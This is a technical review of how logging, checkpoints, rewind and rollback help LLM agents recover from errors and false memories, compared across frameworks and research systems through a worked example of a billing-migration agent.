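To measure how much time and storage an event log needs, the OpenHands team saved and reloaded the events of 433 programming conversations. The median time was 0.20 milliseconds to save an event and 4.1 milliseconds to rebuild a conversation. The longest conversation, with 358 events, took 18.9 milliseconds to rebuild and used 3.4 megabytes of storage. A call to a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds, so the log adds almost no delay.

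In production, the redesigned OpenHands had 30 system failures per 1,000 conversations, compared with 78 for the old version. This is weak evidence for event logs, because most of the old failures came from network connections between components, which the redesign also removed.

L3M, a research harness from Amazon, rewinds an agent by adding a record to its log (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026). The harness computes the model's input from that log. In the shop's case, event 51 would be "rewind to step 7", and after that the harness would leave events 8 to 50 out of the input. L3M also restores files that the agent changed with reversible tools, but it can't take back anything that has left the machine.

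After this kind of rewind, the agent's context no longer includes the email it sent to the accountant at step 41. Because the log still contains the email, the harness can search the discarded events for messages, payments and other outside actions and list them in the new context. This is more reliable than relying on the old agent to list them in a handover note.

ActiveGraph, which Nakajima (2026) presents in *The Log is the Agent*, goes further and treats the log as the agent. Small programs called behaviours monitor a shared graph of objects. When the graph changes, a behaviour may call a model or a tool, and the system appends the results to the log. An event can include a pointer to the event that caused it.

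Under Nakajima's determinism contract, a behaviour must produce the same events each time it runs on the same inputs. It may not read the clock or generate random numbers directly, use outside services except through the framework, or depend on global variables that change. Because a model can reply differently to the same prompt, ActiveGraph stores each reply under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole request: the system and user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. If a behaviour makes an identical request during replay, it gets the stored reply. In strict mode, the system also compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference.

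In Nakajima's worked example, an agent researches three companies and produces 671 events, including those from 103 model calls. Two runs gave identical logs, but both used prerecorded replies, so the result shows only that the bookkeeping works.

In *ESAA* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026), the agent has no permission to write to the log or the project. It submits each proposed change in a fixed format to ordinary code, which checks, logs and applies it. That code can also rebuild the project's task list from the log and compare its hash with that of the stored list, which exposes edits that bypassed the log. This comparison would not expose the shop's error, because a false statement that went through the log would be in both versions of the list.

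ESAA also never reopens a completed task. When someone reports a defect, the system creates a repair task, so the shop's log would show the faulty load followed by its correction. Dos Santos Filho tried the design on two software projects, with 49 and 86 events. The paper compares ESAA's features with those of four other frameworks but includes no experiment comparing their results.

None of these four works measured whether a log helps an agent recover from a false belief. The OpenHands team measured speed and reliability, and the L3M team measured how many programming tasks agents completed under different restrictions. The case for using logs in recovery is so far based on how logs work.

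### Three operations called replay

Developers use "replay" for at least three different operations:

| Operation | What the harness does | Model replies after the chosen point |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Rebuilds the state at a past step from the log | None needed |
| Re-execution | Rebuilds that state, then lets the agent continue from it | New |
| Recomputation | Removes or corrects one past event, then works out again everything that came after it | New wherever the change reached the model's input |

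"Replay" means different things in different frameworks, and confusing the meanings can cause damage. In ActiveGraph, replaying an unchanged run makes no new model calls. In LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, replaying a run executes its steps again. The LangChain documentation page *Use time-travel* warns that model calls and requests to outside services are repeated and may return different results. Someone who replayed the shop's run from step 40 in LangGraph, just to see what the agent had done, might send the accountant a second email.

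Recomputation is what the shop needs, and it can't reuse the replies that the model gave while the error was in its context. At step 9 the model drew its decision from the context $c_9$, which contained the conclusion that the amounts were in euros:

$$u_9 \sim \pi(c_9)$$

Once the harness corrects that conclusion, the context is a different one, $c'_9$. The stored $u_9$ is a sample from $\pi(c_9)$, whereas the repair needs one from $\pi(c'_9)$. Suppose the harness ignored this, deleted event 8 and folded the remaining stored events:

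$$\text{fold}(f, S_0, e_1, \dots, e_7, e_9, \dots, e_{50})$$

The computation would run without an error and give the same result every time. It would also put "amounts are in euros" back into the plan at step 9 and the factor of 100 back into the script at step 15, because the stored replies contain both.

ActiveGraph's hashes guard against this for model calls. The corrected request has a different hash, so the system finds no stored reply and calls the model again. But if the agent keeps one growing conversation, every later request contains the corrected text, so all 42 steps from 9 to 50, including the customer matching, need new calls. If the harness had run the matching as a separate call whose prompt didn't mention the currency, the stored reply would still be valid.

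Stored tool results are riskier, because ActiveGraph looks them up by the tool's name and arguments alone. A query that counts the rows in the billing table is identical before and after the owner restores the database, so the lookup could return a stored count of 40,000 when the correct count is zero. A harness should reuse a stored result only if the data the tool read can't have changed since.

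Nakajima later tested some of ActiveGraph's claims. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) examines 5,540 logs from one project at all 317,296 points where a harness could cut them. Reconstruction worked at every point. Continuing was unsafe at 36,251 points (11%), because the log contained a request to a model but not yet its outcome. At another 120,969 (38%), continuing was safe only if the harness reused the stored replies instead of repeating the calls. The remaining points all came before the run's first model call.

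The same data included 121 real branches, which copied 16,625 earlier events without a mismatch. None of them started after a model call. Only one prepared offline example tested branching at that point, and it used a stand-in for the model. This is good evidence that a branch can copy a history accurately, but weak evidence that a real agent can continue from partway through it.

### Rewind, repair and replay

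Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a form of recomputation for people who run email servers. Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter incorrectly and the server discards good mail for days. Restoring a backup would bring back the old mailboxes but lose everything that arrived in the meantime. Their system works in three steps:

1. **Rewind:** it restores the server's entire stored state to a point before the damage.
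2. **Repair:** the administrator fixes the filter, or makes any other change.
3. **Replay:** it sends the users' recorded requests and the incoming mail through the repaired server.

The replay depends on what the log contains. Brown and Patterson recorded what users wanted, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one", but not what the faulty server did in response, because restoring the server's old results would have overwritten the repair.

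In an agent's log, the owner's instructions correspond to the users' requests, and the model's replies to the faulty processing. Suppose the shop's owner had asked at step 20 to leave out cancelled orders. If the agent continued from step 7, it would never receive that instruction. Recomputation should supply the instruction again but leave out the script from step 15. The harness can tell them apart only if each event records who produced it, as events in ActiveGraph do.

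Recomputation is harder for agents than for mail servers. A repaired server processes each message by fixed rules, but a model may act differently when rerun. If the owner had written "use the second option you listed", the new run might contain no such list, and someone would have to decide what the owner meant.

Both kinds of system also have to deal with people who saw the old results. After a replay, a message that a mail user has already read may disappear. Brown and Patterson's system detects such inconsistencies and compensates for them in a way that suits the application. Similarly, the shop's accountant gets an email with the right figure.

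### What the log has to contain

To run the model again under the same conditions, a harness needs more than the conversation. It should record the following items, or the version of each that was in use:

| Item | Why the harness needs it |
|---|---|
| The full prompt | Different instructions may lead to different decisions |
| The model's version and settings | The provider may since have changed or withdrawn the model |
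| Tool definitions and code | The same call may now do something else |
| Memory reads, with the text retrieved | The same search may return other records today |
| Memory writes | They connect the false record to step 33 |
| The harness's own code | A new version of $f$ can compute a different state from the same events |

Existing systems cover only part of this. L3M stores the system prompt as the first event of each log, but not the short notes it adds to each request for a particular model. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reproduce a request exactly without these notes. Nakajima describes changes to the event format as a continuing burden, because old logs still use the old format.

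A rewind may also have to include the server that runs the model, which may have cached its processing of earlier text. In an experiment with LangGraph, *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) removed a branch from the saved conversation and confirmed that it was gone. The model could still draw on the deleted text because the server kept a cache for each session, and that cache was not rewound. LangGraph makes no guarantees about this cache. A server avoids the problem if it reuses cached work only when the new prompt begins with exactly the text that was cached.

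### What framework checkpoints leave out

Most developers use a framework's built-in checkpoints instead of writing their own log, and these checkpoints usually cover one conversation. LangChain's *Persistence* describes two separate systems in LangGraph. A checkpointer saves the state of a single thread (one conversation) and makes rewinding possible. A store holds long-term memory outside that state, shared by all threads.

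If the shop's agent had saved "the old shop system stores amounts in euros" to a memory store at step 33, neither rewinding the thread to step 7 nor restarting would remove that memory. The owner would have to withdraw it separately.

*Rewind sessions for agents* describes the same limit in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Rewinding restores the state and files of one session, but not those belonging to the user or the whole application, or anything in outside systems. ADK also can't rewind part of a user request. If the owner had asked for the migration in one message and the agent had worked through all 50 steps in response, ADK could undo all of them or none. LangGraph similarly treats a nested workflow as one step by default.

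Other frameworks save much the same state. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), CrewAI, LlamaIndex Workflows and Microsoft Agent Framework save the conversation, task outputs and pending steps, but not the working files or running programs.

*ChronoMem* (2026) adds version control to the long-term memory of ADK agents, saving a snapshot of the whole memory after every write. Rolling back to the version before step 33 would remove the shop's false record. It would also remove every accurate memory saved since then, including any from other sessions, because a rollback restores the entire memory.

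### Choosing the point to return to

A log makes every past state available but doesn't identify the last good one, which is a fair objection to relying on logs for recovery. If the point where the error entered is unknown, a harness with a perfect log can return the agent to any of 50 states, but 43 of them contain the misreading.

The log does make the search easier. If the agent keeps a false belief once formed, a person can find its origin by repeatedly halving the range of steps. They would rebuild the shop agent's state at step 25 and check whether it already took 1999 to mean €1,999. It did, so they would check step 12, then 6, 9, 7 and 8. Six checks are enough for 50 steps, and none requires a call to the model. However, the person has to know which belief to look for. The low accuracy of automatic methods for finding the faulty step suggests that this is often the hard part.

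Rerunning the agent from a candidate point is a less reliable test because the agent might repeat the misreading even from a sound state, as it might after a restart. The harness should therefore add the correct unit to the context after rewinding.

A checkpoint that passed its tests may also turn out to be bad. In the shop's run, the row counts matched at step 30, so a harness might have marked that state as verified. Nakajima lets a later event, such as the discovery of a hazard, lower a log's grade. The owner's discovery at step 50 should similarly cancel the "verified" mark on every state since step 8.

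Because rewinding only adds to the log, a wrong choice of step is also easy to correct. If the owner goes back to step 12 and finds "amounts are in euros" in the plan, they can rewind again to step 7 without losing anything recorded in between. Rewinding restores only the agent's recorded state, though. If the agent loaded more orders or sent another email after the first rewind, the second rewind won't undo that.

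## Rewinding the agent and its environment together

Restoring an agent's context to step 7 from a log does not undo the changes the agent has made to files and databases since then. The shop's owner did the opposite, restoring the database but not the agent. In both cases, the agent's record of events no longer matches the systems it works on.

### Four combinations

In this comparison, the agent's state is its context and plan, and the environment is the billing database and the working folder. The folder holds the conversion script and the file of customer matches.

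| | Database and files stay at step 50 | Database and files return to step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays at step 50** | The agent believes the amounts are in euros, and the database holds 40,000 inflated rows | The agent believes the amounts are in euros, that it has loaded 40,000 rows, and that its script and customer matches exist |
| **Agent returns to step 7** | The agent believes it has not started, but the rows, the script and the matches are all there | The agent's record matches the systems, and neither contains the error |

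If neither the agent nor its environment is restored to an earlier state, the agent has to repair the damage through further actions. Here it can recover every amount by dividing by 100, but it could not recover data if the script had overwritten the only copy.

Rewinding only the environment leaves an agent with a false belief working on a clean database. It would probably write the same script again. It might also skip the loading, since its history shows that step as complete, and produce a month-end report from an empty table.

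If the agent were restored without its environment, it would repeat the customer matching and load the orders a second time, leaving 80,000 rows unless the database rejects duplicates. It might also find the old script in the folder and use it, which would bring back the factor-of-100 error even if the agent read the column correctly this time.

Restoring both the agent and its environment avoids these mismatches, but it discards the customer matches, so the owner should copy that file elsewhere first. As after a restart, the agent could misread the column again and would have no memory of the email.

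### How AgentRewind works

AgentRewind, the system that Zhuang and colleagues built, restores both. Just before each call to the model, it saves a checkpoint that pairs the agent's context with the state of its working folder at the same moment:

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t)$$

A rewind then has four stages:

1. **Recording.** The harness logs every model call and tool call, and saves each version of the folder in a separate store.
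2. **Selection.** The agent asks for a list of up to 80 earlier checkpoints. Each entry summarises what the model wrote next, which tools it used and which files changed. The agent picks a checkpoint $d_k$ and writes a note $m$ about the failed attempt, covering such things as ideas it has ruled out and alternatives to try.
3. **Restoration.** The harness ends the run, starts a new process and restores the folder to $s_k$ and the context to $c_k$. It reads the earlier replies and tool results from the log instead of running anything again, so a message sent before the checkpoint does not go out twice.
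4. **Injection.** The harness adds the new note to the set $M$ of notes from earlier rewinds, and puts the whole set into the restored context.

In symbols, the last two stages are

$$M \leftarrow M \cup \{m\}, \qquad s'_k = s_k, \qquad c'_k = \text{Inject}(c_k, M)$$

The model draws its next decision from $c'_k$. Without the note it would draw from $c_k$, the same context that led to the mistake.

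### The MettleBench experiments

To test AgentRewind, the team built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. The tasks have 640 requirements in total, 5 to 12 each, and the agent must satisfy all of a task's requirements at once. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and recover colleagues' lost work from the same repository. If it finishes removing the passwords first, it permanently destroys the lost work.

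Whenever the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in a fixed order and describes the first one that fails. The agent never sees the full list. A run fails after five consecutive submissions fail on the same requirement. The team measured success and also progress, which is the share of requirements the agent satisfied before the first failure.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. The restarted agents' notes came from the checking program's output, and the rewound agents wrote their own.

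| What returns to an earlier state | Note from the failed attempt | Tasks solved | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent continues | No | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| Files only | Yes | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Context only | Yes | 43.9% | 63.5% |
| Files and context | No | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Files and context | Yes | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Everything, to the start of the task | Yes | 78.0% | 88.8% |

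When only the files were restored, agents solved about three more tasks than when they continued, but their average progress was lower. This is discouraging for the shop's owner, who has restored only the database. The owner may do even worse, because the agents in the experiment had asked for the rewind themselves and knew that the files had changed.

The agent solved about 15 fewer tasks when only its context was restored than when it continued without restoring anything. It resumed from an early point in its history, but the folder still contained the abandoned attempt's changes.

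Restoring both the agent and its environment without a note also did worse than continuing. The rewind removed the checking program's feedback from the context, so the agent had no warning against what it had just tried. The team also ran GPT-5.4 at the setting that makes replies most repeatable, which probably made the agent more likely to repeat the wrong step.

With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, rewinding raised success from 33.7% to 51.2%. Restarting reached 43.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference from rewinding. In two other harnesses running GPT-5.4, rewinding beat continuing by 23.2 and 15.8 points. Rewinding's advantage over the best alternative was modest on tasks where a continuing agent's run was short, and much larger on the others.

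MettleBench suits rewinding well. The same team designed both, and many of the tasks involve ordinary operations that the tools can't reverse, such as deleting a database column. But the team confirmed that every task can be solved without rewinding.

The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. Agents solved 78.7% of the tasks by continuing, 70.8% by restarting and 83.1% by rewinding, so rewinding solved four more tasks than continuing. Restarting did worse than continuing here, although it had done better on MettleBench.

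### Recovering from the same failed state

In another experiment, the team took 50 runs in which a continuing agent had failed five times on the same requirement. They made two identical copies of each agent's context and files, and allowed only one to rewind. Both copies received a record of the failure and a request to identify what the earlier attempt had wrongly assumed or changed. The copies that could rewind recovered in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for those that could only continue.

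The comparison is biased towards rewinding because the team chose runs in which continuing had already failed. It is still good evidence that telling a stuck agent to rethink its assumptions rarely gets it unstuck. Even with rewinding, 70% of the runs stayed stuck.

One task shows how an agent can become stuck. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library that reads FITS files, a format for astronomical images, and then catalogue a collection of images. Six of the files were deliberately malformed to test whether the library rejected them, and the agent had to leave them unchanged.

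The continuing agent repaired the library correctly, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that replaced the six original files with valid images. It made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it finished with 9 of 10 requirements met. Each restart restored the original files but erased the restarted agent's repairs to the library. After 26 restarts, that agent had met 8 of 10 requirements.

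The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the setting. It returned to the checkpoint just before it ran the catalogue program, and this kept the repairs and restored the six files. Its note recorded what the wrong setting had done, and the agent then met all ten requirements.

### When nothing announces the error

In all these experiments, the checking program reported the failure to the agent and described the problem. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on outside validation to identify a stalled run. The shop's agent had no such check, so it would have had no reason to rewind before step 50. The results are more relevant after step 50, when the owner's message alerts the agent to the error, as the checking program did in the experiments.

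Even then, the agent would still hold the false belief when it chose the checkpoint and wrote the note. If the owner says only that the totals are wrong, the agent might blame the script and go back to just before step 15, where its context already contains the misreading. Its note could also carry the wrong unit into the restored context, as a handover note can after a restart.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, give some of these decisions to a separate reviewer, which is another call to a language model. The reviewer inspects the run at intervals, even if the agent hasn't asked for help, and returns sooner when it judges that the run may be going wrong. If it decides on a rewind, it writes a diagnosis $f$. The system then looks for the latest checkpoint $C_i$ at which the cause of the failure is absent:

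$$r^* = \max\{\, i : \text{returning to } C_i \text{ removes the cause in } f \,\}$$

Restoring the latest such checkpoint preserves as much work as possible, but choosing the right one depends on diagnosing the error correctly. If the diagnosis is that the script multiplies by 100, the latest suitable checkpoint in the shop's run comes after step 14. That checkpoint keeps the customer matches but also the agent's misreading of the column, so the agent would probably write the same script again. If the diagnosis is that the agent misread the column, the latest suitable checkpoint comes after step 7.

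The system also controls what passes from the abandoned attempt to the new one. It keeps lessons about how the environment works and records earlier achievements as history. If an observation depended on an action that the rewind undid, the agent should verify it again before relying on it. In the shop example, "one order has the amount 1999 and a receipt for €19.99" would remain useful, while "the database contains 40,000 orders" would be true only of the old attempt.

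On three benchmarks, this raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the comparison methods. The regular reviews could in principle find errors the agent missed. However, the warning signs the system collects for the reviewer include repeated actions, steps with no effect and loops. The shop's run had none of these, so the reviewer would have to notice the misread column from the transcript alone.

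### Restoring the environment and adding a notice

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores more of the environment than AgentRewind does, but leaves the agent's context in place. Its checkpoints cover local files, running programs and the agent's changes to remote services. Most remote services can't return to an earlier state on request, so a program between the agent and the service prepares a way to undo each change. For instance, before the agent updates a database row, this program saves the old values. A rollback undoes the changes one by one, starting with the latest.

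Planarian rejects any request it can't make reversible. In the shop's case, it could have removed the 40,000 rows without a backup. If the email had also gone through Planarian, the program would presumably have blocked it, and the accountant wouldn't have received the false figure. But an agent limited to reversible actions can't do many ordinary jobs. The prototype also handles only database commands and assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which may not be true of a billing system in daily use.

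After a rollback, Planarian gives the harness a notice to add to the agent's context. The notice describes the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts from that point. Guo and colleagues explain that an unmarked history can mislead the agent because it describes effects that no longer exist, while deleting the history loses evidence about what failed. They also want to avoid interfering with how each harness manages its context.

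The shop's agent would learn from such a notice that the rows are gone, but the notice would not change the agent's belief that the amounts are in euros unless someone had added that correction.

In the video game Mario, an agent with Planarian scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't roll back. Across tests on system administration, software configuration and databases, checkpoints and rollbacks added 1% to 3% to the completion time. None of these tests compared Planarian's notice with rewinding the context. The closest evidence is indirect, because it comes from a MettleBench variant that didn't use the notice. That variant restored the files but left the context in place, and it solved 65.9% of tasks, compared with 87.8% when both were restored.

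The two designs may suit different failures. When a game character dies, the agent needs its earlier position back, but its memory of the fall is accurate and useful. The shop's agent has a false memory, and keeping its context would also keep the reasoning behind that memory.

### Going back within one subtask

AgentRewind returns everything to one moment, so the shop would lose the sound work of steps 10 to 14. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to an earlier point within a single subtask and keeps the work from the others. It applies to agents whose work follows an explicit structure of states and permitted actions.

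Rerunning a faulty subtask may not be enough, because other subtasks may already have used its result. In one example, one subtask finds times when three people are free, and another picks a time and sends the invitations. Someone then discovers that the first subtask used an outdated calendar. The harness could easily rerun that subtask, but the invitations would still be for a time that might not be in the new list.

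DART saves up to three kinds of checkpoint for each subtask: at its start, when it has completed a stable piece of work, and at its end. It normally uses the first two kinds. A checkpoint after the start counts as a safe boundary only if it passes four tests:

- **Decidable:** the system can tell exactly which run of which subtask it belongs to.
- **Closed:** the subtask has reached a complete result at that point, with nothing half finished.
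- **Separable:** resuming there repeats only this subtask's work.
- **Controllable:** the rules for the subtask's outside effects permit a return to that point.

Before restoring anything, DART also checks whether a completed later subtask has used the faulty result. If one has, or if an irreversible action has occurred since the restore point, DART reruns the whole task instead of rolling back locally.

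The team tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks. When recovery had to preserve completed work, returning to the start of the failed subtask never succeeded. DART succeeded every time and repeated only one or two actions, while rerunning the whole task repeated a median of about 17 to 29. LangGraph's own checkpoints failed in the scheduling version of this test. In an audit of 47 recoveries, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and the team judged all 47 decisions correct.

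These results don't cover silent errors, which Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude. The failures in their tests were visible, such as errors and timeouts. People also had to define the subtasks, their inputs and outputs, and the allowed rollbacks in advance.

In the shop's case, the script and the email both used the agent's reading of the column, so DART would not allow a local rollback and would rerun the task. Yang and colleagues describe a full rerun as always safe, though wasteful. That seems too strong when an agent has acted outside its own systems, because a rerun would not recall the email already sent and might send another.

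### Checkpoints that cover only part of the state

*Safe to Resume?* provides a general description of what a checkpoint leaves out. It treats an agent system as a set of components, such as the conversation, the working folder and a tool's running process, each with its own state. A checkpoint covers some subset $K$ of them. After a rollback at time $t_r$, the agent resumes from

$$\widehat{X} = \big( (s_i)_{i \in K},\ (\rho_j)_{j \notin K},\ W^{t_r} \big)$$

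Here $s_i$ is the saved state of a component that the checkpoint covers, $\rho_j$ is whatever state an uncovered component is in, and $W^{t_r}$ is the outside world as it is now. These states can come from different times, so their combination may never have existed during the run.

Suppose the shop's checkpoint covers only the conversation. After a rewind, the context dates from step 7, the script from step 15 and the long-term memory from step 33. The accountant's inbox contains the email from step 41, and the database is a backup from before the loading. Even if each part is an accurate copy from its own time, the agent could still reuse the script or load the false memory.

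Existing systems differ in how much of the agent and its environment they save. Framework checkpoints leave out the working files, which coding agents usually save. The cloud service E2B saves a whole virtual machine, including its memory and running programs, but not remote services.

Some systems also rewind files and conversation by different amounts. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, can return project files to a much earlier version, but it removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Even within the working folder, AgentRewind doesn't restore files that contain secrets. If the folder is a Git repository (a store of a project's past versions), the agent's changes to that history remain after the files are restored.

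According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a complete rollback must also remove the abandoned turns from the saved session, undo unfinished writes to long-term memory and clear the model server's cache. The paper reports that a leftover cache changed a decision in 25 of 63 audited cases.

### What coding tools let users restore

Several coding tools let the user choose what to rewind. In Claude Code, a user can restore the code, the conversation or both to the point just before an earlier prompt. Anthropic warns that this doesn't undo file changes made through shell commands or most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). If the shop's agent had created its customer file by running a script, choosing "both" would rewind the conversation but leave that file in place.

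Cline, another coding agent, offers the same three choices and saves the project's files after every tool use, including shell commands. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes the main use as undoing code changes while keeping the conversation, which suits a coding mistake that followed a sound discussion. It recommends restoring both when the agent misunderstood the request. That advice fits the shop better, since its faulty code followed from a false belief.

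Google's *Manage sessions and history* describes the same choice in Gemini CLI, the company's command-line agent. An optional feature also saves a checkpoint before the agent changes a file. As Google's *Checkpointing* explains, restoring a checkpoint brings back the files, the conversation and the tool call the agent was about to make, which the user can then run, edit or ignore. If the shop's owner restored the checkpoint from just before the agent wrote its script, the tool would propose the same script again, and the conversation would still contain the reasoning that supports it.

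None of this documentation includes measurements of how often each choice leads to a successful recovery.

### Effects that a rewind cannot undo

Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollback. Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent has stored, such as a false memory. Workflow rollback compensates for a task the agent has partly completed. External-effect rollback undoes something that has already happened in the outside world, such as a payment. In the shop's case, these are withdrawing the memory about euros, removing the loaded rows and dealing with the email.

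Rollback was the rarest capability in the survey by Ding and colleagues. They found it in 27 works, but that count covers all three kinds of rollback, and they believe external-effect rollback is rarer still. No work from before 2025 had any rollback mechanism, while 9.5% of those from 2026 did. They found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's state had become corrupted, or what resources it took. The AgentRewind experiments measured something similar with paired recoveries, but in agents stuck on a task rather than agents with false long-term memories.

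The most anyone can do about a sent email is send a correction, and the agent can do that only if it knows about the email. AgentRewind's note could include it, but the agent might leave it out, so it is safer for the harness to list outside actions from its log.

An agent that has forgotten an action may also repeat it. Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent may send a slightly different version of an earlier request, which the receiving service treats as new. A filter that blocks exact duplicates would not stop the shop's agent from sending the accountant a second estimate in different words.

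Sometimes nobody knows whether an action took effect, for example because the connection failed before the service replied. Wang and colleagues note that retrying the action can create a duplicate, and recommend keeping its outcome marked as uncertain until the service's records show what happened. After a rewind, the note should therefore list such actions separately from those the agent knows it completed.

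## How false memories reproduce themselves

Suppose the shop's owner restored the database and the agent's context but overlooked the long-term memory from step 33, "the old shop system stores amounts in euros". A month later, a new session moves the shop's supplier invoices. It loads the memory, multiplies the invoice amounts by 100 and finishes without an error message. It then saves a new memory, "supplier invoices from the old system need converting from euros to cents". If the owner now deletes the memory from step 33, the new one will still mislead the next session.

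| Term | What happens | In the shop | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | A false record stays in the store | The memory from step 33 is still there a month later | Delete that record |
| Propagation | The record affects what the agent does | A new session inflates the supplier invoices | Keep the record out of the context and repair the invoices |
| Reproduction | The agent's work produces a new record with the same error | The session saves its own memory about supplier invoices | Find the new record and delete it too |

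### Why deleting the first record fails

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe reproduction as a chain:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{new}}$$

A stored rule in the agent's context influences how the agent carries out a task, and the harness records the run. Later, the agent retrieves a set of run records that includes this one and draws a new rule from them. If the old rule was wrong, the new rule can repeat the error even when the old one is no longer in the context.

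Deleting $s_{\text{parent}}$ leaves the rules derived from it and the run records unchanged. In the shop's case, the harness may still have a full record of the supplier session, in which the agent multiplied every invoice by 100 and nothing appeared to go wrong. An agent reviewing that record for lessons could derive the euro rule again, even after the owner had deleted both memories.

Wang and colleagues split the chance of this happening into three factors. Call a rule faulty if an evaluation has marked it as harmful. Let $q$ be the chance that the retrieved run records include one made with a faulty rule in context, $\alpha$ the chance that the agent then writes a faulty rule, and $\eta$ the chance that the harness stores it. The chance of a new faulty record by this route is

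$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability is 18% each time the agent writes a rule. The owner could reduce $q$ to zero by excluding every affected run record, but would need to know which memories were in the context during each run. Rejecting every faulty rule before storage would reduce $\eta$ to zero, but someone would have to recognise each one as faulty.

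The evidence that agents reproduce errors in this way is weak. Wang and colleagues marked a rule as faulty if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a faulty ancestor were more often faulty themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could have produced this pattern without inheritance, and the paper doesn't give the number of rules in each group.

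### How a store becomes mostly clean or mostly false

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, observed reproduction more directly, in a much simpler loop. They invented a company and a figure for it, such as 68.91 million, and made a false version by changing one digit. A store began with ten records of the figure, of which either one or nine were false. At each of 150 steps, the harness gave the model eight records picked at random, asked it a plain question about the figure, and added its answer to the store, which was append-only.

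Let $f$ be the fraction of stored records that are false and $k$ the number of records retrieved per step. The copy function $\gamma(j/k)$ is the probability that the model gives a false answer when $j$ of the $k$ retrieved records are false. With eight records retrieved, this probability for Gemma 3 27B was at most 10% when up to six were false, 93% when seven were false and 100% when all eight were false.

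When false records are rare, a simple threshold determines whether their share grows. A retrieval includes a false record with probability of about $kf$. If the model copies a lone false record with probability $c = \gamma(1/k)$, a new record is false with probability of about $kfc$. The false share grows if this exceeds the present share:

$$kfc > f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c > \frac{1}{k}$$

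Suppose a store has 100 records on one question, one of them false, and the agent retrieves eight at a time. The threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%. The false record turns up in 8% of retrievals.

| Copy rate | New records that are false | Expected false records after 100 more | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 3 of 200 | Rises from 1% to 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.4 of 200 | Falls from 1% to 0.7% |

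The table ignores small changes in the share along the way. Even in the second row, the expected number of false records goes up. Adding correct records makes the false ones a smaller share of the total but doesn't remove them.

To test the threshold on real facts, the team used the capitals of 36 places, with another real capital as the false answer. Comparing the copy rate with 1/8 correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. But predicting a fall every time would also have been right in most runs, because the stores began 10% false and only about 19 runs ended mostly false. The team also measured the copy rates during the runs they were predicting, rather than beforehand.

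Prior knowledge partly protected the models. When every retrieved record was false, they copied the error 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well, 41% of the time for those they knew best, and always for invented facts. The shop's currency unit is more like an invented fact, since the model can't have learned it in training.

Few stores ended with a balanced mix of true and false records. In 220 runs that used invented facts and started with 90% false records, the false share ended above 51% in 173 runs, at or below 31% in 39, and in between in only 8. This happens because copying becomes more likely as false records accumulate, so each false answer raises the chance of another and each correct answer lowers it. When the team replaced the model with a program that answered falsely 30% of the time regardless of what it retrieved, more than a third of runs ended in that middle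 range.

An agent's first answer can strongly affect its later ones. In two Gemma runs, the model's first retrieval contained seven false records and one true one. In one run it answered correctly and went on to give the right answer 148 times out of 150. In the other it answered falsely and never gave the right answer. Chen and colleagues picked these two runs as the most extreme of 44, and the two used different invented facts. Across the 220 runs, the choice of fact accounted for 58% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model for 6%.

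Those runs used five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Two larger models did no better from the same starting point. Stores written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended mostly false in all 20 runs, and those written by GPT-4o did in 14 of 20.

### Early checks, majority filters and source marks

Chen and colleagues also tested ways to keep such a store clean. In one experiment, they added 15 verified true records during the 150 steps to stores that began 90% false. The share of runs that ended mostly false was 20% when they added the records at the start, 33% when they spread them evenly, 40% when they added them all at the end, and 47% when they added none. Each group had only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a larger experiment with 220 runs per group and more verified records.

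Early records change the store's overall accuracy more because the store is still small. Adding 15 true records to a store of ten, nine of them false, cuts the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding them to a store of 145 that is 90% false cuts it only to 82%. The shop's owner would therefore gain most by checking a memory about the currency unit when the agent first saves it, before other sessions build on it.

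Other changes had opposite effects depending on how the store began:

| Change to the loop | Store began 10% false | Store began 90% false |
|---|---|---|
| Store an answer only if it agrees with most of the retrieved records | Helped | Made things worse |
| Mark each record with its source | Harmless in four of five models | Helped in two of five models |
| Rank records by similarity instead of picking them at random | Runs ending mostly false fell from 53% to 3% | They rose from 93% to 100% |

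The majority filter is a simple consistency check that protects whichever answer is already more common. When most of the stored memories are false, it rejects the model's correct answers. In a repeat with three models, the share of false memories ended at 73%, 75% and 93% without the filter, and at 99% for all three with it. Real memory systems use more elaborate filters, which the team didn't test.

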